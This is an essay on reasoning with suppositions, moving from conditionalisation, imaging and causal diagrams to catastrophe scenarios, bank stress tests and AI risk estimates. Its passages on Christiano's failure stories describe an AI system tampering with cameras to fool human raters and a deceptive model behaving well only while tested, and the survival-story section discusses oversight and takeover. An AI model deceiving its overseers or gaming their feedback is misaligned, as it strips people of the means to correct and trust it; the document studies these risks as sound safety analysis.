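We can add a supposition to what we know in two ways, and they can give opposite results. Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2021) use a well-known example in *Four Approaches to Supposition*. If we suppose that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, then someone else did, because we know that Kennedy was shot. If we suppose that Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, then Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed.

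Supposing that something *is* so (the indicative) means changing one's opinions as if one had learned it. Supposing that it *were* so (the subjunctive) means changing them as if something from outside had made it true and disturbed as little else as possible. Each kind of supposition has a standard rule for revising numerical probabilities.

The rule for "if it is so" is conditionalisation. We discard every case in which the supposition is false and scale up the remaining cases until they add up to 1, keeping their proportions. This gives the conditional credence P(B|A), the probability of B on the supposition of A:

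P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

The rule for "if it were so" is imaging, which the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1976. We move the probability of each case in which the supposition is false to the most similar case in which it is true.

An imaginary official at the ministry has the credences about a particular day shown in the second column below. The figures are invented, and far too high for any real day, to keep the arithmetic simple. She then supposes a blackout in each of the two ways.

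| Case | Before supposing | If there is a blackout | If there were a blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm and blackout | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Storm, no blackout | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Blackout, no storm | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |

To conditionalise, she discards the two cases without a blackout. That leaves "storm and blackout" at 0.04 and "blackout, no storm" at 0.01, so the probability of a storm rises to 0.04/0.05, or 80%. To image, she must decide which blackout case is most similar to each case without one. If she keeps the weather the same, she moves the 0.06 to "storm and blackout" and the 0.89 to "blackout, no storm", so the probability of a storm stays at 10%.

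The 80% is the probability that there is a storm if the power turns out to be off. She would want to know this if she woke up in the dark and wondered what had happened. The 10% is the probability that there would also be a storm if something unconnected with the weather cut the power. This is the right number to use if she is thinking of switching off the grid for a drill, because doing so would not make a storm more likely.

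A planner who confuses the two questions can make a bad plan. Suppose that half of all such storms also knock out satellite phones, whether or not the grid fails, and that nothing else disables the phones. If there is a blackout, the chance that the phones are out is half of 80%, or 40%. If there were a blackout and the weather stayed as it was, the chance would be half of 10%, or 5%. A planner who pictures an ordinary day and then removes the electricity will use the 5% figure and tell hospitals to rely on satellite phones, even though the phones fail in 40% of blackouts.

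*Subjunctive conditional probability* (Schwarz 2018) associates "if it is so" with testing hypotheses, and "if it were so" with planning, explanation and liability, among other things. The phones seem to be an exception, since buying them is part of a plan. But Schwarz has in mind someone comparing what each of her options would cause, and the ministry will not cause the blackout it is preparing for, which would probably result from a storm.

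Schwarz also notes that this simple form of imaging has difficulty when no single case is most similar. Suppose he had tossed one of the coins in his pocket. It could have landed heads or tails, and because he didn't toss any of them, no amount of information about the coins or the laws of physics would tell us which. A more general version of imaging divides the probability among several cases, for instance half to heads and half to tails, but the user has to say how to divide it.

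### What the comparison of the rules establishes

People often decide whether to accept a claim, without assigning it a probability. Eva and colleagues therefore compared four theories, one with probabilities and one without for each of the two ways of supposing.

In their example of supposing without numbers, a woman named Philippa looks into a dark room. She knows it contains a book and a magazine, one on the table and one on the floor, but she can't see which is where. If she supposes that the book is on the floor, she should conclude that the magazine is on the table. If she instead supposes that the book were on the floor, as though something had just put it there, she should conclude nothing new about the magazine, because it would still be wherever it was.

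To compare the theories, Eva and colleagues assumed that a person accepts a claim when its probability reaches some threshold above one half. They then checked whether she would accept the same claims with and without numbers. For "if it is so", the main obstacle is that the standard theory without numbers requires anyone who supposes something consistent with her beliefs to keep all of those beliefs.

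Conditionalisation can violate this. Say a hospital manager accepts whatever is at least 90% probable, and she is 92% sure the generator will start. She thinks there is a 20% chance that nobody has serviced it, so she accepts neither that it has been serviced nor that it hasn't. If she supposes that nobody has serviced it, the probability that it will start falls to 70%. She then no longer accepts that it will start, although the supposition contradicted nothing she believed.

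Eva and colleagues show that such conflicts disappear if the threshold is no higher than about 0.618 (1 divided by the golden ratio) and the person's beliefs are consistent and include everything that follows from them. With a threshold that low, the manager would already believe that somebody had serviced the generator, so the supposition would contradict her beliefs and the requirement wouldn't apply. Few people would want a hospital to accept claims so readily, and the manager's reaction seems sensible as it is.

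Eva and colleagues also found conditions under which imaging agrees with the non-numerical theory of "if it were so". They found none under which conditionalisation agrees with that theory, or imaging with the non-numerical theory of "if it is so". So the distinction between "is" and "were" doesn't come from using numbers. But these results don't show how to calculate probable consequences without a probability for the supposition. Conditionalisation and imaging both start from credences in every case, including the supposed one, and conditionalisation requires that credence to be above zero. The non-numerical theories don't need those credences, but they yield only a list of claims to accept.

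### Adding causes

Imaging depends on which cases count as most similar, and it is easy to choose badly. Suppose the official images on a storm instead of a blackout and keeps the state of the grid fixed. She moves the 0.89 to "storm, no blackout" and the 0.01 to "storm and blackout". The probability of a blackout stays at 5%, so she would conclude that storms have no effect on the grid.

In *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026) avoid mistakes like this by starting from a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In their example, an office has a fire alarm. The probability of a fire is 0.005. The alarm goes off in 98% of fires, and 15% of the time when there is no fire. A fire also makes the building hot, and the alarm leads people to evacuate.

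When Alice, an employee, supposes that the alarm *is* ringing, she treats the ringing as something she has observed. Her credence in a fire rises from 0.005 to 0.032, and her credence that the building is hot rises from 0.055 to 0.08. When she supposes that the alarm *were* ringing, she treats the ringing as something somebody has caused, perhaps by tampering with the alarm. She deletes the arrow from fire to alarm, sets the alarm to ringing and recalculates. Her credences in fire and heat don't change. Either way, she becomes 98% confident of an evacuation, because evacuation depends only on the alarm.

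The same procedure works for the storm example, where the arrow runs from storm to blackout. If the official supposes that there were a blackout, she deletes the arrow and leaves the probability of a storm at 10%. If she supposes that there were a storm, she has no arrow to delete because none points to the storm, so the probability of a blackout becomes 40% (0.04/0.10), as it would if she conditionalised. The diagram gives her a reason to hold the probability of a storm fixed in the first case but change the probability of a blackout in the second.

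Gebharter and colleagues derive both ways of supposing from a single diagram, and they extend the method to partial suppositions, which raise the probability of something without making it certain. For example, the official might suppose that a blackout has a 50% probability. The probability of a storm rises to about 43% if she treats this as evidence, but stays at 10% if she treats it as the result of outside interference. There was no generally accepted rule for the second kind of partial supposition, and Gebharter and colleagues propose one.

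An account like this can only be as good as the diagram. For a catastrophe nobody has lived through, the ministry may be as unsure about the arrows as about the numbers.

### Does P(B|A) require P(A)?

Textbooks usually define P(B|A) as the ratio P(A and B)/P(A). On that definition, the ministry can't be 40% confident of a blackout given a storm unless it has a probability for the storm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, Ramsey's definition of conditional probability presupposes the same ratio, although his test seems to let people argue about "if p, will q?" without that ratio.

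Hájek (2003) argued in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that conditional probability is more basic than unconditional probability, contrary to the textbooks. He grants that anyone may use P(B|A) as shorthand for a ratio. But people said things like "it's likely that q, given p" long before the formula existed, and philosophers use the idea to explain learning and decision-making. The formula is therefore a theory about something we already understood, and it could be wrong.

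Hájek thinks the ratio formula for conditional probability fails in several kinds of case. In one kind, the condition is possible but has a probability of zero. Suppose a meteorite is equally likely to strike any point on the Earth's surface. The equator is a line with no area, so the probability that the meteorite strikes it is zero, and the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. Yet if the meteorite does strike the equator, the probability that it strikes in the western hemisphere is clearly one half.

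The most important case for scenarios is a condition that has no probability at all. Hájek suggests that a person may lack a credence in something she is still deciding whether to do. A minister deliberating about whether to shut down the grid may have no credence that she will, yet be almost certain that hospitals would switch to their generators if she did. Statisticians do something similar when they calculate how probable the data would be for each value an unknown quantity might have, without assigning probabilities to those values.

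Hájek proves that every assignment of probabilities has infinitely many such trouble spots, where a genuine possibility has a probability of zero, an infinitesimal or vague probability, or no probability at all. He still requires P(B|A) to equal the ratio when both probabilities exist and P(A) is above zero, so the official's calculations are unaffected. But if Hájek is right, engineers can reach the 40% figure by testing transformers and studying weaker storms, and the ministry can use it without estimating how often severe storms occur.

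One reply is that the ministry's staff have a credence in the storm whether they admit it or not, and that we could discover it by offering them bets. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti identified a person's credence with the betting price she thinks fair. So we could offer the official a ticket that pays $100 if a severe storm comes, and insist that she name a price at which she would either buy or sell it.

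Hájek accepts that someone with no credence might become willing to bet after thinking about it, or under coercion. But that doesn't show that she had the credence beforehand. She may have formed an opinion because we asked for one, or picked a number to end the questioning. If we don't press her, she might pay no more than $2 for the ticket and sell it for no less than $20, in which case she has no single price to report. The method also works badly for disasters, because $100 is worth less to someone in a city where the shops can't open, and worth nothing if nobody is left to pay it.

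Bets can even support Hájek. Suppose an engineer sells a ticket that pays $100 if a storm blacks out the country, and promises a refund if no storm comes. A buyer who thinks $40 is a fair price has a conditional credence of 0.4 in a blackout given a storm, and she can reach it without considering how often storms come. The refund works like the lapse in Ramsey's test. So people can judge what a storm would do without assigning the storm a probability, even if we can always make them produce one.

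### What the missing probability leaves open

To find the overall probability of a blackout, however, the official does need the probability of the storm. Call it s. By the law of total probability, which averages over the two kinds of weather:

P(blackout) = P(blackout|storm) × s + P(blackout|no storm) × (1 − s)

From her table, P(blackout|storm) is 0.4 and P(blackout|no storm) is 0.01/0.90, or about 0.011. Without a value for s, she could say only that the probability of a blackout is between about 1.1%, if the storm is certain not to come, and 40%, if it is certain to come. More careful work on the transformers would not narrow this range much, and confirming that the 0.4 was exactly right would not narrow it at all.

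Even a rough limit on s, the probability of a storm, narrows the range considerably. If she can put s between 1% and 20%, the range shrinks to between about 1.5% and 8.9%. Whether that is narrow enough depends on what she wants to use it for.

She also needs s to reason backwards from the blackout to its cause. With the same two conditional figures, the probability that there is a storm given a blackout is about 27% if s is 1%, 80% if s is 10%, and 90% if s is 20%. Engineers can study how a storm leads to a blackout without knowing how common storms are, but they need to know this to say how likely it is that a storm caused a particular blackout.

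### Chaining suppositions: the survival stories

Some writers use a series of suppositions to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that nobody can estimate directly. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, do this for the destruction of humanity by AI over the next few thousand years. They count near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as destruction, as well as extinction. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

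- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any systems that do have the goal of destroying humanity.

AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues first estimate the probability that there is no technical plateau. Then they suppose that there is none, and estimate the probability that there is no ban either. They suppose that both have failed and estimate the probability that alignment fails, and finally they suppose that all three have failed and do the same for oversight. Multiplying the four numbers gives the probability of destruction. It varies enormously with the estimates:

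| Chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones fail, in the order above | Probability of destruction |
|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
| 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% |

The optimist in the top row gives each story nine times the chance of success that the pessimist in the bottom row gives it, but their probabilities of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561.

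Cappelen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the probability of destruction is significant, say at least 5%. They argue that every story faces serious difficulties. A ban, for example, would need worldwide agreement among parties who are racing each other, and oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years. Someone who gives the two plateaus together a chance of at most 80% leaves at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the probability of destruction under 5%, she must then think alignment or oversight has at least a 75% chance of saving us, which Cappelen and colleagues consider a strong opinion.

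The problem of the storm also applies to this method. The method produces an overall probability because its first number, the chance of no technical plateau, is unconditional. Someone who gives alignment and oversight each a 50% chance of failing, but has no idea whether AI will ever become extremely powerful, can say that if it does, the probability of destruction is 25%. But she can say only that the overall probability is between 0 and 25%.

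Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the multiplication but objects to the numbers people are likely to put into it. He first objects that the stories overlap. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which would work only if that AI were aligned. So if we suppose that alignment has failed, we should also rule out the methods of oversight that depend on it. Grossi thinks that someone with no information, who might have given every story 50%, should cut oversight to 25%. The probability of destruction then rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%, or to about 10.4% if some methods of oversight also depend on a ban.

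Grossi's exact figures are doubtful. He treats aligned AI as certain to make oversight work, so if alignment has a 50% chance, oversight by aligned AI must have at least a 50% chance too, but his calculation gives it 25%. He also assumes that possibilities we know nothing about are equally likely, which he admits is controversial. His general point is still good. Cappelen and colleagues do tell readers to suppose that the earlier stories have failed, but readers can easily write down 50% for oversight without working out what that supposition rules out.

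Grossi also objects that there may be survival stories nobody has thought of. Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding another entry for these, but Grossi thinks there is no sensible way to choose its probability. If the unknown stories together have a 50% chance of saving us, the 6.25% falls to about 3.1%. If there are four, each with a 50% chance, it falls to about 0.4%. People are bad at foreseeing what a technology will do. Engineers first developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first declined to patent the laser because nobody there could see a use for it in telephones.

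This objection does more damage to a lower limit on the probability than to an upper limit. An unknown way of surviving can only lower the product of the other four numbers, so anyone confident of those numbers can still treat 6.25% as an upper limit. But Cappelen and colleagues want to conclude that the probability is *at least* 5%, and for that they need some assurance that unknown ways of surviving would not save us.

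Finally, Grossi points out that trying to achieve one kind of survival may change the chances of another. Suppose governments try to ban research on powerful AI. Research loses its funding, but someone eventually builds a powerful system anyway. By then, oversight methods may be out of date, and the system may learn from the historical record that humans tried to prevent its existence. Oversight and alignment would both be less likely to succeed than if nobody had attempted a ban.

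Cappelen and colleagues' chain uses a single number for oversight, supposing there is no ban. But there may be no ban because governments tried and failed or because they never tried, and according to Grossi the chances differ between these cases. Someone estimating the probability of destruction can average over the two, but a government deciding whether to attempt a ban needs to know what would happen if it tried and if it didn't. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the probability of destruction given a particular safety strategy may be more relevant to choosing a strategy.

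## What can a supposed catastrophe show without a probability?

Without a probability for the storm, the official at the energy ministry can't work out the overall probability of a blackout. But she could still use the storm scenario to refute a colleague who says that the hospitals are safe, to find the weakest points in the country's defences, or to write instructions for the day a storm comes. None of these uses obviously requires her to say how often storms come.

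### Refuting a claim of safety

Suppose the colleague says that hospitals can't lose power because each has a generator. The official describes a storm that brings down the grid. The generators burn all their diesel in three days, and no more arrives in time. If this sequence of events is possible, the colleague is wrong, whether its chance is one in ten or one in a million, because he said that hospitals can't lose power at all.

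Mathematicians refute general claims in the same way. For example, the number 2 refutes "all prime numbers are odd". But anyone can check that 2 is an even prime, whereas the storm hasn't happened, so a story about it refutes only claims about what can happen. If the colleague had said that hospitals almost certainly won't lose power, he could have accepted the whole story and kept his opinion.

### Christiano's failure stories

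In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center that year, described how he studied AI safety. He wanted a training scheme that would keep AI systems from deceiving people or resisting correction, whatever the systems learned. For each scheme he thought of, he tried to tell a plausible story in which it produced either a dangerous system or one too weak to compete with unsafe rivals. If he found such a story, he rejected the scheme and looked for another.

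One of the schemes he rejected relies on human feedback:

1. An AI system watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after each action it might take.
2. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings.
3. In use, the system searches for actions whose predicted videos would get high ratings.

In Christiano's failure story, the system comes to understand the world better than the people rating its videos. Some plans would then give it influence in ways it can predict but the raters can't see. It could use that influence to tamper with the cameras so that they show a pleasant fiction. A fiction can look better than any real future, so the search in step 3 would pick a plan that produces one.

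Christiano thought something like this was fairly likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. His method didn't require him to decide whether it would. He rejected the scheme because he could see no contradiction between the story and what he knew about the world.

He had practical reasons for this demanding standard. People can usually think of a way for a scheme to fail much faster than they can measure how a system behaves. A scheme that survived would also be useful to someone who had no idea how AI would develop. But he did use a probability to decide whether the search was worth his time. He guessed he had a 25% to 50% chance of finding a scheme for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story.

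### How much detail does a counterexample need?

Christiano called a story plausible if somebody could fill in its missing details without contradicting anything known about the world, though other writers use the word differently. He tested a story by filling in some of the details himself. For the story about the cameras, he might say what the system was working on, how it hid its tampering and how it searched for plans.

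Sometimes the details of a story exposed a contradiction. Christiano challenged a later scheme with a story about a system that predicted its camera images by simulating the world atom by atom. The computer running the simulation was part of that world, so it would have had to simulate itself in full detail along with everything else, which is impossible. He gave up that version, then found a less extreme one that he couldn't rule out.

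Rohin Shah, the researcher who created the Alignment Newsletter, objected in the comments that trivial stories can pass this test. For any scheme, one can suppose that the designers fail to consider some circumstance, and that the system learns a rule that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in this one. When that circumstance arises, disaster follows. There is presumably some way to fill in the details, so the story seems to pass the test, and a similar story would refute every scheme anyone could propose.

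Christiano replied that he started from stories like this one, but then asked what about the rule and the circumstance led to disaster. He would add detail wherever the story looked doubtful. Since nobody can specify the billions of numbers inside a large AI model, he had to accept the story after a limited number of challenges, and he agreed that deciding when to stop took judgement. Shah thought that the method depended on Christiano's judgement and that he couldn't apply it himself, but he didn't conclude that it was bad.

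Failure stories are less complete than mathematical counterexamples. A mathematician can refute a claim about networks of points and lines by drawing a whole network for which the claim is false. Nobody can write out a whole course of events, as Christiano acknowledged, so anyone who tells a failure story claims that a complete version exists but doesn't produce it.

Whether a story counts as plausible also depends on how much the storyteller knows. If the official has never looked into the hospitals' fuel stores, she can consistently suppose that they hold diesel for three days when they really hold enough for three months. Her story then shows only that nothing she knows rules out the hospitals losing power, not that they really can lose it. That is still a good answer to a colleague who claims to know that the hospitals are safe but has no more evidence than she has.

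Christiano left ARC for a government post and returned as its executive director in the summer of 2026. ARC now works on a different problem. Its researchers hope to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically. Repeated testing may miss a failure that occurs once in a billion uses, and a deceptive model may behave well only while it is being tested. The researchers therefore want to estimate the frequency from the model's internal calculations, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

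They are a long way from doing this. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one researcher's own view, describes an estimator that beats ordinary sampling for a simple kind of network, on average over random settings of its parameters. A trained model's parameters are far from random, and the researchers hope to correct for this by giving the estimator a description of what training has built into the model. But they don't yet fully understand a single interesting example. If they succeed, they will have an estimate of how often a disaster would happen, which no failure story can provide.

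### Finding a bank's breaking point

The official may already accept that the hospitals can lose power and want to know what would cause it. Banks use reverse stress tests for questions of this kind. In an ordinary stress test, a bank starts from a scenario, such as a halving of house prices, and calculates what it would lose. *Reverse Stress Testing*, an entry in the online Open Risk Manual, describes the opposite procedure, in which the bank supposes that it has failed and works back to what could have caused the failure.

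This definition matches the one in the stress-testing guidelines of the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards for supervisors in the European Union. The guidelines have applied since 2019. EBA's *Final Report on Guidelines on Environmental Scenario Analysis*, published in November 2025, treats them as still in force and adds guidance on environmental stress tests. An invented bank might carry out a reverse stress test as follows:

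1. **Choose the failure.** The bank has £7 billion of capital, the cushion that absorbs its losses. This is 14% of its risk-weighted assets, a total of £50 billion in which riskier loans count for more. The directors judge that nobody would do business with the bank if the ratio fell to 7%. If the risk-weighted assets stay the same, it would take a loss of £3.5 billion to get there.
2. **Look for losses of that size.** The bank has lent £20 billion to property companies. If a quarter of these loans default and the bank loses 40% of the money on each, it loses £2 billion. It also holds £15 billion of government bonds whose market value has fallen by 10%. It loses £1.5 billion if it has to sell them, but nothing if it can wait until the government repays them.
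3. **Connect them in a scenario.** Neither loss would ruin the bank alone. But a property slump might frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, and the bank would then have to sell the bonds to pay them.
4. **Judge the scenario's likelihood.** The directors estimate how likely a slump is, and how likely depositors are to panic if it comes.
5. **Decide what to do.** They might sell some bonds early, raise more capital or accept the risk.

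By the end of step 3, the directors have learned, without using a probability, that the safety of the bonds depends on the depositors staying calm. An ordinary test of the property loans would have shown a loss of £2 billion, leaving the capital ratio at a comfortable 10%. The directors found the dependence because they started from failure and so had to look for another £1.5 billion. This dependence is part of how the bank works and would exist even if property prices never fell.

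Every bank has some scenario that would ruin it, since no bank survives if all its borrowers default. The directors therefore learn little from finding a ruinous scenario unless it is a mild one. They can sometimes tell which of two scenarios is milder without probabilities. For instance, a scenario in which 25% of the property loans default and the bonds fall by 10% is milder than one in which 30% default and the bonds fall by 12%.

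However, the bank would also fail if about 44% of the property loans defaulted and no depositor panicked. This scenario has more defaults than the one in step 3 but no run on the bank, so neither is milder in every respect. To say which is closer to happening, the directors need a common scale. Analysts who search for ruinous scenarios by computer often use probability and look for the most likely scenario in which the bank fails.

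The rules also take likelihood into account. Open Risk Manual explains that the bank estimates how likely its ruinous scenarios are. Britain's rules for banks contain a similar requirement, and require a bank to take measures if its risk of failure is unacceptably high by its own standards. A bank that stopped after step 3 would have a list of weak points but no way to decide which to spend money on.

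### Plans to use only if the event occurs

A hospital manager can use a supposed blackout to write a plan that begins "if the grid fails". Suppose her generator has enough diesel to run the whole hospital for three days, or intensive care alone for much longer. She thinks that if there is a blackout, there is a 60% chance that it will end within three days. She makes these estimates of how many patients would die under each plan:

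| Plan | If the blackout is short (60%) | If the blackout is long (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| Run intensive care only | 2 | 5 | 3.2 |

She should plan to run only intensive care. Her averages assume a blackout happens, so she has not had to say how likely one is. If she gave it a probability s, the expected number of deaths from blackouts would be 3.2s under this plan and 8s under the other. The first number is smaller for every s above zero, so a colleague who thinks blackouts are a hundred times rarer than she does should still choose the same plan.

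The manager does need some idea of how long a blackout would last. If only 5% of blackouts lasted more than three days, running everything would lead to one death on average and running only intensive care would lead to about 2.2, so she should run everything. A rough estimate is enough, because running only intensive care is better if the chance of a long blackout is more than about 12%. These credences are conditional on a blackout happening, and engineers who know how long it takes to replace a transformer can give her evidence for them.

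The argument also depends on the plan requiring no time or money until the grid fails. Writing a page of instructions requires little of either, but drills take up time that nurses could spend with patients, and a bigger fuel tank costs money even if no storm comes. How much is worth spending beforehand usually depends on s. A plan can also change s. For example, if grid engineers know that every hospital can run for a month without the grid, they may be slower to replace old equipment.

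Christiano now has to make this sort of calculation about his own work. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes ARC's approach as a backup plan in case existing methods of controlling AI fail before AI is broadly superhuman. He puts the chance of this at 20% to 30%. People would then probably have only months or years to find a replacement, so he wants to do much of the thinking in advance.

That means spending years on research that may turn out to be unnecessary, when he could spend them on something else, so he also estimates the benefit. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. These figures are guesses, but he could not have decided between ARC and other jobs just by observing that existing methods might fail.

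### Ten steps at 90%

If every step of a proof preserves truth, its conclusion is as certain as its premises, even after a thousand steps. The steps of a scenario are usually only probable, so its conclusion becomes less certain as the steps add up.

Say the ministry's scenario gets from the storm to the closing of the hospitals in ten steps, and each step is 90% probable given the storm and all the steps before it. To find the probability that the whole sequence happens if the storm comes, we multiply 0.9 by itself ten times:

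| Number of steps | Probability that all of them happen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |

A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each convincing, but the whole sequence will probably not happen even if the storm comes. For the sequence to be 90% probable, each step would have to be about 99% probable. When the ministry discharges the supposition, it can conclude that if the storm comes, there is at least a 35% chance that the hospitals will close, but not that they will close.

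The probability that the hospitals close is at least 35%, not exactly 35%, because they might close for some other reason, such as the generators breaking down before the diesel runs out. The 35% is the probability of only one route to the disaster, and a route that looks improbable may be one of many.

In one sequence that Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a hazard involving AI leads to serious effects in the world, which spread widely and resist intervention. A catastrophe for civilisation follows, then a failure to preserve or recover what people need to survive, and finally extinction or another permanent loss. They insist that each transition needs its own argument, and that evidence for one is not evidence for the whole pathway. They also warn that blocking one pathway may leave others open.

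Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the probability of extinction. This is consistent with their aim, because they can identify the barriers that would have to fail without knowing how likely each is to fail. But a reader who concludes that extinction is likely has gone beyond their analysis. Even if she gave each of the six transitions a 90% chance, the whole sequence would have only a 53% chance once the hazard had appeared.

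### Adams's limit on uncertainty

A planner might hope to keep doubt under control by making her reasoning strictly valid. The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out how far this helps. Let u, the uncertainty of a claim, be 1 minus its probability, so a claim with a probability of 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.1. Adams showed that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion C is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises:

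u(C) ≤ u(P₁) + u(P₂) + … + u(Pₙ)

This holds for plain statements because the conclusion of a valid argument can be false only when at least one premise is false. The probability of that can't be more than the sum of each premise's probability of being false.

To use this result, the planner has to turn her scenario into a valid argument by adding premises such as "if the pumps lose power, the taps will run dry". Her conclusion then follows with certainty from the premises, so the only doubt is about the premises themselves. She calculates every probability on the supposition that the storm comes, which makes the storm certain and means it adds nothing to the sum. She can therefore apply Adams's result without knowing how likely the storm is.

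The result doesn't help her much, though. Ten premises have a total uncertainty of 1 if each has an uncertainty of 0.1. By Adams's limit, the uncertainty of her conclusion is then at most 1, which is true of any claim. Her argument is valid and each of its premises is probably true, but these facts alone don't guarantee anything about how probable the conclusion is.

The limit is lower than the 35% obtained by multiplying, but multiplying was correct only because each 90% already took the earlier steps into account. Suppose instead that ten hospitals have one generator each, and that exactly one generator is broken, though nobody knows which. Each generator then has a 90% probability of working. If the premises are that the first generator works, that the second works, and so on, it follows that all ten work, but that conclusion has a probability of zero because one is broken.

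Adams's limit is more useful when the premises are nearly certain. With ten premises at 99% each, the conclusion must be at least 90% probable. A mathematician can ignore the limit because she hardly doubts her premises, so even a long argument leaves her conclusion nearly certain. Someone planning for a month without electricity has few premises that safe, and nearly every premise she adds increases her total doubt.

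### Why a terrible outcome is not a contradiction

People sometimes treat a terrible outcome as if it refuted a supposition, much as Saccheri treated his repugnant triangles. An argument against building a dam might run:

1. Suppose the council builds a dam above the town.
2. Then the dam could burst and drown 5,000 people.
3. That would be terrible.
4. Therefore the council should not build the dam.

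Line 3 doesn't contradict anything, so it can't show that any earlier line is false or, in particular, that the dam won't burst. The severity of a disaster doesn't make it impossible. Few people would argue outright that a dam is safe because its collapse would be too horrible, but dismissing a scenario as unthinkable comes close to this.

Line 3 also isn't enough to support line 4. Without a dam, the river may flood, and that would be terrible too. If imagining a disaster were enough to rule out a policy, the council could neither build the dam nor leave the river alone. It has to ask how likely each disaster would be under each policy.

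Suppose the dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting in any year, so that it would kill one person every two years on average. Suppose also that the town has a 1 in 50 chance each year of a flood that would kill 100 people, and that the dam would prevent it. Building the dam would then prevent two flood deaths a year on average. A burst would kill fifty times as many people as a flood, but building is still the safer choice. If the yearly chance of a burst were 1 in 1,000, the dam would kill five people a year on average, and the council would do better not to build it. The argument in lines 1 to 3 is the same in both cases.

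People who object to averaging lives in this way, and say that a council should never risk drowning 5,000 people, still have to say what counts as a risk. Leaving the river alone could also drown 5,000 people, if a flood far worse than any on record came down the valley. If the objectors think that such a flood is too unlikely to count, they are judging likelihood too.

Christiano rejected training schemes because of stories whose likelihood he didn't know. He was looking for a scheme with no plausible way of failing, and one plausible story of failure is enough to rule a scheme out, so he didn't make the council's mistake. A company deciding whether to use a scheme he had rejected would have to compare it with the alternatives, which might be worse.

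## Do people keep what they suppose apart from what they believe?

An official who spends a year working on a supposed solar storm may come to think that one is likely, although she has learned nothing about how often such storms occur. Supposing a storm doesn't logically commit her to thinking it likely, but if people find it hard to keep the two apart, an exercise that leaves out probabilities may still change what its participants expect. Philosophers of technology have accused each other of letting suppositions turn into beliefs, and psychologists have run experiments on whether people do this since the 1970s.

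### From "if" to "then"

In the 2000s, ethicists wrote a great deal about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. They often discussed things nobody could build, such as machines that read thoughts. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, accused them of a sleight of hand that makes such technology seem inevitable. A writer begins a sentence with an "if" about a technology that may never exist and ends it with a "then" about a problem that needs attention now.

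His clearest example is about ageing. The argument he attacks goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that medicine could stop people from ageing.
2. Then we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder.
3. Therefore anyone who now doubts that the research will succeed is complicit in murder.

Nordmann does not object to the step from line 1 to line 2. Conditional proof lets us conclude that *if* medicine could stop ageing, we would have to ask the question. Line 3 drops the "if". It also replaces the question with a verdict, and puts people who doubt a line of research in the same position as people who withhold a treatment that works.

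Other cases are less blatant. Paralysed patients with brain implants could spell out words at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, around 2006. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, patients might communicate at about the speed of natural speech by 2020, assuming a similar rate of progress. Nordmann objected that readers would take "assuming a similar rate of progress" as a virtual assurance. He also argued that there was no trend to extend, because selecting letters by concentrating is not a slow version of transmitting thoughts.

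The extrapolation was optimistic but not absurd. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had communicated through an implant at 62 words a minute, a little under half the speed of ordinary conversation. The implant detected her attempts to move her mouth, so he was right that such devices were not progressing toward reading thoughts, though that may not matter to a patient who wants to talk to her family.

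He contrasts this with global warming. He says people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it rather than calling for an ethics of life under water.

Nordmann objects to suppositions only when people start to treat them as foresight. Descartes imagined a demon that deceived him about everything he perceived, and philosophers have learned from the story without believing in the demon. Similarly, someone can learn something about what she values by asking whether she would choose her own body and mind if she were free to pick any.

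### Is ethical attention scarce?

Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is a scarce resource, so people who devote it to incredible futures have less for the present. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, call this an opportunity cost. They say ethicists were worrying about the privacy of thoughts while mostly overlooking deep-brain stimulation, an existing treatment for Parkinson's disease that can also alter a patient's mood and even personality.

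The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that speculation is a red herring, and that ethicists should work on the issues where they can do the most good, which need not be the ones most likely to arise. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies preparing for a very improbable outcome if it would be bad enough. A disaster with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing ten million people would kill 100 people a year on average. It might deserve more attention than a familiar hazard that kills ten a year.

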